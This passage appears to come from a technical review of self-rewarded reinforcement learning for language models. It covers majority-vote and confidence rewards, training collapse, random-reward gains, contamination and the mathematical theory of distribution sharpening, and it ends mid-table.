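| 60 | 49.6 | 53.4 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 49.6 |

The base model's early gain came from learning to put answers it could already find into the required format. These scores count a right answer only if it is in that format. Over the first 20 steps, the number of right answers in the wrong format fell from 31 to 1, while the total number of right answers hardly changed.

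The paper's totals for right and wrong answers at step 40 are evidently swapped, because an accuracy of 52.6% corresponds to 261 right answers out of 496. The model had lost 30 of its original 291 right answers, not the 56 implied by the stated totals.

Formatting also makes the two models look more different than they are. If right answers in the wrong format count, the base model started at about 58.7% and had lost roughly 13 points by step 80, compared with 14 for the tuned model. Unlike the tuned model, the base model first had to learn the correct format.

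The study's division into base and tuned models is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but Alibaba uses those names for the tuned versions and adds "Base" to the names of the base versions. The outputs also suggest that the models were tuned. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B reasons for about 2,900 tokens and finds the correct answer, 9/256, but starts checking it another way and reaches the length limit before boxing it. After 40 steps of entropy training, it boxes the answer. By step 80, it makes an arithmetic error on a polynomial problem for which it originally found the right answer, and boxes the result without checking it.

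If models such as Qwen3-4B count as tuned, tuned models can gain a great deal when their main problem is failing to finish their responses. Under the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 79.8% on MATH500 by step 60, well past the supposed turning point at step 20. On AIME 2025, where responses could be almost seven times as long, it rose from 50.0% to 61.5% in the first 20 steps and then fell to 30.8% by step 80. AIME is a small test, but the contrast suggests that shorter responses explain much of the gain on MATH500.

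### Entropy as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model's initial policy entropy determines whether it gains. Base models usually start with higher entropy than their tuned versions, so a reward for certainty has more uncertainty to remove. To test this, they blended the weights of a base model and a tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{blend}} = r\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

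They then trained each blend with the self-certainty reward.

| Share of tuned weights, $r$ | Initial entropy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 (tuned model) | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The pattern fits the entropy explanation, but blending changes much more than entropy. A model with 20% tuned weights may already format its answers correctly, and would then have little to gain whatever its entropy. Counting the wrongly formatted answers from each blend would help separate the two explanations.

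He et al. argue that if high entropy helped, base models should do better. Instead, in both the Qwen and Llama families, base models start with higher entropy but collapse sooner and have lower reward accuracy. This objection is only partly fair to Zhang et al., who use entropy mainly to explain early gains, because a model can gain a lot at first and still collapse early. The objection does show that high initial entropy does not make training last.

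Zhang and colleagues need a second factor, knowledge of the subject, to explain why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving under self-certainty training. Its MATH500 score rose from 53.2% to 67.0% over the full 80-step run. But the run may have been too short to show a decline. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, the same model collapsed after about 200 steps of self-certainty training on mathematics.

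### Why tuned models can gain less but last longer

He and colleagues compared several kinds of pretraining and tuning by training models on DAPO-17k with the majority-vote reward.

| Family | Starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Base | Majority-vote reward reached 1 by step 180 |
| | Instruction-tuned | Majority-vote reward reached 1 by step 180 |
| | Extra mathematics pretraining | Majority-vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 |
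| | Tuned on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | Majority-vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Base | First to collapse, by step 40 |
| | Extra mathematics pretraining | Second to collapse |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | Third to collapse |
| | Instruction-tuned | Last to collapse |

Each family therefore has tuned models that stay stable longer than the base model, but the benefit depends on the kind of tuning. For Qwen, training on worked solutions helped, but ordinary instruction tuning did not. Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of the worked solutions, because DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was already stable without them.

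These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments show both the size of a gain and the time until collapse, which are separate measures. When the reward was average sequence probability, Qwen2.5-3B had collapsed by step 20 and its tuned version by step 80. With token entropy, the base model had collapsed by step 40 and the tuned one by step 60. The tuned model lasted longer each time, but its accuracy was falling for most of the time before it collapsed.

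Tuned models can also gain from self-rewarded training. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* gives average scores on 12 mathematics and science tests for three models, two of them tuned (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B). The last three columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Score before training | Reference answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
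| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | +2.9 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | +12.1 | +11.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | +4.6 | +4.5 | +4.3 |

The scores come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so they leave out any later collapse. At that checkpoint, voting gave each model between 83% and 98% of the gain it got from reference answers. Llama gained little from either, so much of the difference between models may reflect how well they respond to reinforcement learning in general.

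### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. use this connection to predict which models will benefit most from reference-answer training. They train each candidate with the majority-vote reward and record the step at which its reward accuracy falls below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. Models that collapse later should benefit more from reference-answer training.

In tests on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, models that collapsed later in self-rewarded training improved more when trained separately with reference answers. Improvement was measured on AIME 2024 after one epoch of training on DAPO-17k. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this improvement better than a common alternative, the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

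The test also takes less compute than the training it predicts. To speed up collapse, He and colleagues updated on one problem at a time. The seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, and their ranking stayed much the same as with larger updates. The runs took about 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for reference-answer training.

He and colleagues call the correlation strong, but they give no coefficient and it is based on only seven models. Three of the models collapsed by step 22 and the other four at step 112 or later, so the correlation could come mostly from the difference between these two groups. If so, the test would be of little use for choosing between similar models.

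They also say that the method needs no reference answers. This is true of the training, but a researcher needs reference answers to compute reward accuracy.

### Pretraining and faithful reasoning

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* investigates why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting while the other models failed. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles under three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, partly wrong labels, and self-assigned rewards.

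The models differed even when they trained on reference answers. With eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum training reward after 55 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B after 170 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. Llama fit the training problems fastest but generalized the least. By the time the reward leveled off, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 10.8 points, compared with 29.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers interpret rapid reward saturation as memorization.

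The experiment with wrong labels suggests why this matters for voting. The researchers replaced some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is the kind of error a majority vote makes. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama got worse when 50% or more were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of how many labels were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. However, these labels stayed fixed during training, while the labels in majority-vote training change.

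Llama saturated quickly, but its responses were more varied than Qwen's. On mathematics, Llama lacked faithful reasoning, which the researchers define as reasoning that logically supports the final answer, whether or not the answer is right. As judged by another language model, Llama's reasoning often did not justify its answers even when they were correct.

Faithfulness separated the models better in some subjects than in others. In science, nearly all models scored high on it, and on graph puzzles Llama and Qwen scored about the same. The researchers therefore used a combined measure, the diversity of only the faithful responses, which matched the ranking in all three subjects. Because they chose this measure after seeing where the simpler ones failed, it needs testing on new models.

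They also continued pretraining a copy of the Llama-3.2-3B base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text to see whether it would become more robust. They then tuned both the original and the copy on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions.

| Preparation | Result of majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | No improvement, or decline |
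| Final solutions only | No improvement, or decline |
| Extra pretraining, then final solutions only | No substantial improvement |
| Full reasoning traces | Modest improvement |
| Extra pretraining, then full reasoning traces | Largest improvement |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many ways. It shows that, with suitable preparation, a model that previously failed can improve under majority voting. It also helps explain He and colleagues' Qwen results, in which worked solutions from a reasoning model stabilized training but ordinary instruction tuning did not.

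The role of faithfulness is less certain. Tuning on reasoning traces made the model's reasoning more faithful, but it also taught the model to write longer solutions and used almost four times as many tokens as tuning on final solutions. Any of these differences could have contributed.

### Gains from random rewards

Some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards that had little, no or negative correlation with the right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

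Many of the self-rewarded results come from Qwen models and MATH problems. A 20-point gain in that setting does not show that the model's votes or confidence supplied useful information. A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings would be a good control.

Random rewards should have no systematic effect, since right and wrong responses are equally likely to earn them. Researchers disagree about what produces the gains.

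*Spurious Rewards* attributes the amplification of a model's existing habits to a bias in GRPO. It proposes that the bias comes from clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops receiving upward pushes once it passes 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Common behavior therefore has an advantage even if the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math models often write solutions in the style of Python code without running it, and they are more accurate when they write this way, so strengthening the habit could raise their accuracy.

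*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math's training data was contaminated with test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the 7-billion-parameter model reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the network. But it assumes that questions were leaked if the model's answers to them changed from wrong to right during training.

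*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains from random rewards. A random reward does harm when it is given to a wrong response, and a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses. Stronger models should therefore suffer less damage and be more likely to improve.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on successive checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Some runs with random rewards led to large gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which the model cannot have memorized. They then compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with one from shortly afterward, when training had moved to more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

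| Source of the responses | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from either set. Both had the same number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward, so that number cannot explain the difference. Something in the later checkpoint's previous training made it more responsive.

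In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction evidently prompted useful behavior that random updates could strengthen.

The typical effect is much smaller than the headline figures. Training on the earlier checkpoint's responses took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to as high as 80.0%, but its average gain was 4.5 points. Random rewards can improve a well-prepared model, but not reliably.

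Different explanations may be right for different models and tests. Contamination probably matters for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, but it cannot explain gains on new problems. The weak-supervision study used only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and cannot explain why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved there under majority voting.

### Whether gains fade as models get stronger

A model that already formats its answers correctly and finishes them within the length limit cannot gain much by learning to do so. These easiest gains therefore disappear as models improve. The evidence for a general rule that stronger models gain less from self-rewarded training is much weaker.

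Larger models sometimes gain more. He and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math models on one set of competition problems and found that, after majority-vote training, the model beat the original's majority vote over 1,024 answers by 11.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 17.3 points at 7 billion. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a similar difference for a simpler method, fine-tuning on responses that agree with the model's own majority. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and by 9.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

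A tuned model can also start with higher accuracy than its base version and still improve. When He and colleagues had models check their own Countdown solutions, the tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base version's final accuracy, and ended above 80%. It succeeded with both checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one. Here the ability to follow instructions made the self-assigned reward more reliable.

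Larger models seem to collapse sooner. Under majority voting, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to fit noisy rewards. Newer models may be more stable, since the Qwen3 models they tested lasted longer than comparable Qwen2.5 models.

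That trend with size is based on two pairs of models, and none of the models compared in this section has more than 8 billion parameters. *JURY-RL* (2026), a more recent study of training without labels, uses models with 1.7 to 7 billion. These experiments provide no direct evidence on whether models above 30 billion parameters would gain less, collapse sooner or both.

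## The theory of self-improvement as sharpening

A model that trains on its own votes or confidence often becomes more accurate for a while, even though it receives no outside information about the problems. This seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality from information theory, which implies that a model cannot create new information by reworking its own outputs. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gain by supposing that the model has hidden knowledge, which it can use to recognize a good response but not reliably to produce one. Training then makes this knowledge easier to use without adding to it.

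Computational complexity gives a reason to expect such a gap. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known.

Huang and colleagues call any score that comes only from the original model a self-reward, $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$. A sharpened model is one that almost always gives the response with the highest score:

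$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y} \, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

The theorems use the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole response, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. In practice, the model only needs to give the top response more than half of the probability. At each step, the next token of that response is then more likely than all the alternatives together, so greedy decoding will find it.

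### Two ways to train a sharpened model

In filtered fine-tuning, the simpler route, the model generates $N$ responses to each prompt, a program keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and the model trains on the kept responses.

The other route is reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average self-reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form:

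$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the self-reward is the log-probability, this simplifies to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, rescaled to sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability before rescaling, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely response approaches 1.

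*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reached the same target without training. Its algorithm repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and tends to keep versions to which the base model assigns higher probability. It came close to GRPO trained with correct answers on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, a programming test, which is good evidence that base models have hidden knowledge.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, connected Karan and Du's sampling method to the reinforcement learning objective. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% on MATH500 with ordinary sampling and 71.4% with Karan and Du's method. After they fine-tuned the model on its own sharpened responses to 500 other problems, it scored 64.3% with ordinary sampling.

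### Coverage and exploration

A model can learn to favor its top response only if that response turns up during training. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable response to prompt $x$:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average number of samples it takes to see the top response once. If each token in a 500-token response has a probability of 0.99, the response appears about once in 150 samples. If each has a probability of 0.95, it appears about once in 140 billion.

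Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Filtered fine-tuning comes close to this limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that coverage is good in practice, citing findings that repeated sampling usually produces a desirable response. But those findings don't measure $C_{\text{cov}}$, since thousands of differently worded solutions can reach the right answer even if each one is extremely rare. Their results for a looser goal, where any response with close to the maximum log-probability counts, seem more relevant to long solutions.

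Exploration can get around the limit. An algorithm called XPO adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses, rather than relying on the original model to produce the top response. This helps if the scores of some responses carry information about others. For a simple class of models with $d$ features, filtered fine-tuning can need a number of samples exponential in $d$, while XPO needs only a polynomial number. The proof also assumes that the top response is more likely than every rival by a fixed factor. Most of the self-rewarded runs described so far had no exploration bonus, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

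### Tests with 50 responses per question

Huang and colleagues tested whether high self-reward goes with correctness by having seven models answer questions from six tasks: grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, logic puzzles, and college-level biology, physics and chemistry. Each model wrote 50 responses per question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest log-probability.

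The selection rule beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one task, and every task had at least one model that improved, but some combinations got worse. Sometimes the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative. In other cases, the rule picked short responses that left out the reasoning, as it did for GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics. Majority voting and log-probability per token generally brought larger gains.

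The 50 responses almost always included a right answer, but this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge on four of the six tasks. Those tasks were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so 50 random guesses would nearly always include the right answer too.

The researchers also tried filtered fine-tuning on four combinations that had done well in the first test. Accuracy rose by between 1.8% and 19.2% relative to greedy decoding. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not show whether the gains would last.

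### When the highest-rated response is wrong

The theorems guarantee that training raises the self-reward, but whether accuracy also rises depends on the model and the problem. Tomihari and Sato sharpened a network with random weights, and its self-reward rose from −13.4 to −12.4 per token while its accuracy stayed at zero.

Even a good model's most likely response can be useless. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) cites work in which exact searches for the most likely translation often returned an empty string. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida and Goyal (2023) found several kinds of degenerate top responses in versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They argue that this can happen even if a model has learned its training data perfectly. If 1% of the training examples were empty, such a model would give an empty response a probability of 0.01, far higher than that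 of any particular well-written page.

Voting avoids this problem by pooling all the responses that reach the same answer, but the most common answer can also be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, a vote among 64 responses was less accurate than a single response on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither the level of agreement nor token entropy predicted which problems voting would help with. More training data may not solve this either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* derives an error bound with a term for the mismatch between pseudo-labels and the truth, and that term need not shrink as the number of examples grows.

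### An example in which two self-rewards disagree

Suppose a model has one possible response that gives answer A, with a probability of 0.2, and six that give answer B, with a probability of 0.1 each. The remaining 0.2 is spread evenly over 20 responses with other answers. The most likely response gives A, but B gets 60% of the votes on average.

The table shows the best possible policy under each reward as the KL penalty gets weaker. For voting, it assumes that the pseudo-label stays at B.

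| $\beta$ | Exponent $\alpha$ | A, log-probability reward | B, log-probability reward | B, majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 30% | 63% | 71% |
| 1 | 2 | 39% | 59% | 80% |
| 1/3 | 4 | 73% | 27% | 97% |
| 1/7 | 8 | 98% | 2% | 99.9% |

If B is correct, the log-probability reward raises accuracy slightly, then lowers it almost to zero. If A is correct, the same reward raises accuracy from 20% to 98%, while voting lowers it toward zero.

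The result also depends on how the model picks its tokens. If the responses that lead to B all begin with the same token, greedy decoding picks that token because it has 60% of the probability. Karan and Du use a similar example to show that sharpening whole responses differs from lowering the temperature at each token. Sharpening whole responses favors tokens with a few very likely continuations. They see this as an advantage in reasoning because it steers the model away from tokens that lead only to unlikely responses. Here, the same preference makes the model abandon B, the answer it reaches most often.

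Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the exact condition for sharpening to help on a single problem. Let $P$ be the probability of a correct response, and let $\mu_C$ and $\mu_I$ be the average log-probabilities that the original model assigns to correct and incorrect responses, with both averages taken under the sharpened policy. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)(\mu_C - \mu_I)$$

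Sharpening helps as long as correct responses are more likely on average than incorrect ones, but it can start to hurt as $\alpha$ increases. In the example with B correct, $\mu_C$ is −2.30 throughout. At first $\mu_I$ is −3.11, because the 20 rare responses pull the average down. By $\alpha = 4$, nearly all the wrong responses give A, so $\mu_I$ has risen to −1.61 and further sharpening hurts.

The best exponent also varies across real problems. Xiao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 MATH500 problems with exponents from 1 to 16. Accuracy reached 100% on one problem at an exponent of 2, but peaked on another only at 16. Using the best single exponent for all the problems gave an average accuracy 13 percentage points lower than using the best exponent for each problem.

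Their method adjusts the exponent for each problem based on whether the more likely responses also agree with one another. It outperformed a fixed exponent on mathematics, programming and science tests. But agreement is itself a self-reward, so correcting probabilities with it can still favor a wrong answer that many responses share.

### Fixed and moving rewards

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the original model sets the self-reward once and for all. In the runs that collapsed, the reward came from the policy as it changed. A simple calculation shows how this strengthens sharpening. Suppose each round of training reaches the best policy for a reward equal to the previous policy's log-probability, while the KL penalty still refers to the original model. The exponent then changes as follows:

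$$\alpha_{k+1} = 1 + \frac{\alpha_k}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2$, the exponent stops at 1.5 under a fixed reward and approaches 2 under a moving one. With $\beta = 1$, it stops at 2 under a fixed reward, but under a moving one it grows by 1 every round without limit. The experiments used much lighter penalties than either.

In this idealized calculation, the ranking of the responses stays the same, so a reward that changes during training cannot by itself make the model favor a different response. In practice, training on other problems can change the ranking (a later section covers the evidence).

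Collapse can also happen when the reward function is fixed. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models to maximize log-probability under the original model, which stayed fixed. Accuracy rose and then collapsed, while the reward kept improving. The table shows MATH500 accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in percent.

| Reward | Length during training | Early-stopped checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
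|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's log-probability | Variable | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Original model's log-probability | Fixed | 63.1 | 60.0 |
| Reference answers | Variable | 66.8 | 66.9 |

Mittal and colleagues attribute the unstable training to this reward's bias toward short responses. When they scored all responses at the same fixed length, so that stopping early brought no advantage, training became much more stable.

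The tests that chose the best of 50 responses would rarely have selected a degenerate response with a probability of 0.0001, because it would appear in only about one in 200 sets of 50. Reinforcement learning can keep raising such a response's probability over hundreds of steps. Mittal and colleagues argue that sharpening without training works well partly because it does not fully optimize the objective. But with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Karan and Du's training-free method did worse than ordinary sampling on three sets of harder competition problems.

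Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, found that training was stable when they used the original model's majority votes as fixed labels. The two results are compatible because the original model's most common answers are often right, whereas the response with the highest total log-probability may be too short to contain any reasoning. Fixing a self-reward is therefore safe only if the responses that maximize it are good.

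### Whether all self-rewards are forms of sharpening

He and colleagues extend the sharpening theory to the rewards that researchers actually use. They write them in one formula:

$$r(x,y) = \psi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} H(q^i, \pi_\theta^i)\right)$$

Here $H(q,\pi) = -\sum_v q(v)\log\pi(v)$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model's distribution $\pi$ gives little probability to values that are likely under the comparison distribution $q$. The set $I$ contains either every token position or a single entry for the final answer. The sign $\sigma$ is +1 or −1, and $\psi$ is an increasing function.

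| Reward | Comparison distribution $q$ | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Every token equally likely | +1 |
| Token entropy | The model's own next-token distribution | −1 |
| Sequence probability | All probability on the token actually written | −1 |
| Majority vote | All probability on the response's own final answer | −1 |

For majority voting, $\pi$ is an artificially sharp distribution that gives all the probability to the model's most likely answer, rather than the model's ordinary distribution over answers. The formula then gives a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for any other, which matches a vote among infinitely many responses.

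The formula usefully classifies these rewards, but it does not by itself prove that they sharpen anything. If $q$ is the model's own distribution and $\sigma$ is +1, the formula rewards high entropy, which flattens the distribution. He et al. rule this out by choosing the sign to suit each comparison distribution. They say in the abstract that all rewards of this kind converge toward sharpening, but when they state the framework, they say only that it covers most of them.

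The general argument is a proof sketch for rewards with a negative sign. It relies on a condition that more probable responses always earn higher rewards:

$$\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x) > \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x) \;\Rightarrow\; r(x,y_a) > r(x,y_b)$$

Whole-response probability meets this condition by definition. Majority voting fails it in the example above, where the path to A is twice as likely as any path to B but receives a reward of 0, while each path to B receives 1. Voting does meet a version of the condition that compares the total probabilities of answers instead of the probabilities of individual responses. Rewards averaged over tokens can fail the original condition when responses differ in length. For example, the short guess in the earlier table was more likely as a whole than the longer solution but scored worse on both averages. He et al. acknowledge that self-certainty does not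 meet the condition and needs a separate analysis.

The common self-rewards all favor some kind of certainty, but they do not all sharpen the same distribution. Whole-response probability favors the most likely response, voting favors the most likely answer, and token averages favor text that is easy to predict. This fits the different ways the models failed. "Amplifying existing preferences" is a loose description of a model that fills its responses with repeated text, since the original model may hardly ever have written that way.

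*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a different theory of improvement without feedback. Sharpening scores each response separately, whereas coherence optimization looks for the most compressible and jointly predictable behavior across many contexts. The paper shows that debate between models is an exact case of this and that some other methods are closely related. It also proves that, within a class of similar approaches, using a pretrained model to judge what is predictable optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Looking at many answers together might expose a model that answers 0 to everything, which a separate vote on each problem cannot do. But a constant answer is very easy to compress, so the pretrained model would have to judge it implausible enough to outweigh that advantage.

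## A mathematical model of training on one problem

The sharpening theory describes the policy that training aims for. Several groups have modeled training on a single problem to study how a model reaches that policy and whether it can still move away from a wrong answer during training. They leave out the reasoning and track only the probability of each final answer.

### The full update

He and colleagues start with an idealized round of majority-vote training. The model votes once, and training continues on that vote until it reaches the best possible policy, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ measured from the policy that cast the vote. If the majority answer had probability $p$ before the round, its new probability $p'$ satisfies

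$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With $\beta = 1$ that factor is about 2.72, so a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. The other answers shrink in proportion, and if the correct answer is one of them and starts at 0.30, it falls to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03.

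The odds keep growing because each round measures the KL penalty from the latest policy. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) measures it from the original model instead. Training then multiplies the original odds only once, so with $\beta = 1$ the majority answer stops at a probability of 0.64. The choice makes little difference with the light penalties used in practice. At $\beta = 0.005$ the multiplier is $e^{200}$, so a single full round would make the majority answer practically certain.

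Cordero-Encinar and Duncan wanted to know how many votes it takes to be confident that the winner is the model's most probable answer. For an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and leading answers with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, they estimate

$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30 and an error rate of 10%, this gives about 322 votes. After one full update with $\beta = 1$, it gives 17. The reduction was smaller in the experiments. With a limit of 100 votes per MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 86.5 votes on average before training and 61.2 after training on a related reward. The guarantee covers only which answer the model prefers, so when that answer is wrong, training makes it as easy to certify as a correct one.

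### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Real training takes a small step after each vote, which covers only part of the full update. He and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes this process under two assumptions:

- **Majority stability.** The answer that wins the first vote wins every later vote.
- **Effective learning.** The probability of the majority answer rises at every step.

By the theorem, this probability converges to 1, and its distance from 1 eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. Responses that end in the first majority answer keep their original probabilities relative to one another, and the probabilities of all other responses converge to 0.

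As stated, the assumption of effective learning is too weak. A probability that goes from 0.40 to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, halving its distance to 0.80 each time, rises at every step but never passes 0.80. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the full update. The remaining distance then shrinks near the end by a factor of at most

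$$1 - \eta_{\min}\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right)$$

This equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only if every step completes the full update. With $\beta = 1$, one full update more than halves the distance, but if each step covers only 1% of the full update, halving the distance takes about 109 steps.

He and colleagues checked both assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answers started with between 7% and 15% of the probability and reached 80% to 91% by step 20 and 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50. On each problem, the same answer won every vote. From step 20 on, the remaining probability halved about every five to nine steps. This decay is roughly geometric, as the theorem predicts, but far slower than $e^{-1/\beta}$ would imply for a light penalty.

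This test favors the assumption of majority stability, because the model's most probable answer almost always wins a vote among 1,024 responses. He and colleagues usually sample eight responses, and a less probable answer can then win a close vote. Lin and colleagues found that vote flips typically became more frequent early in training. These flips contradict the assumption while the outcome is still undecided.

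The winning answer's probability can keep rising even when the winner changes, so its rise does not support He and colleagues' further claim that the majority must be stable. Suppose that answer A has a probability of 0.40 and answer B 0.35, and B wins a vote by chance. One full update with $\beta = 1$ raises B to 0.59 and lowers A to 0.25. The majority share has risen from 0.40 to 0.59, as the theorem requires, but the majority answer is now B instead of A. With small steps, a reversal would usually take several such chance wins.

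### The average drift

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) calculates the average effect of a small step without assuming a stable majority. In the simplest case, a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the model samples three responses per step. Let $p$ be the probability of A. The easiest quantity to follow is the log-odds of A, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the two answers are equally likely.

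Under GRPO, three identical answers produce no update. A two-to-one vote for A raises $z$ by a fixed amount, and a two-to-one vote for B lowers it by the same amount. These votes have probabilities of $3p^2(1-p)$ and $3p(1-p)^2$, and the difference between them is $3p(1-p)(2p-1)$. The average change in $z$, called the drift, is therefore proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The drift equals $F$ for the simplest policy-gradient method, which uses the raw rewards, and $\sqrt{2}\,F$ for GRPO. The choice of method changes the speed of training but not its direction.

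The table compares this drift with the one from reference answers, using the plain method for both. A positive number means that A gains.

| Probability of A | Majority vote | Reference answer is A | Reference answer is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.072 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
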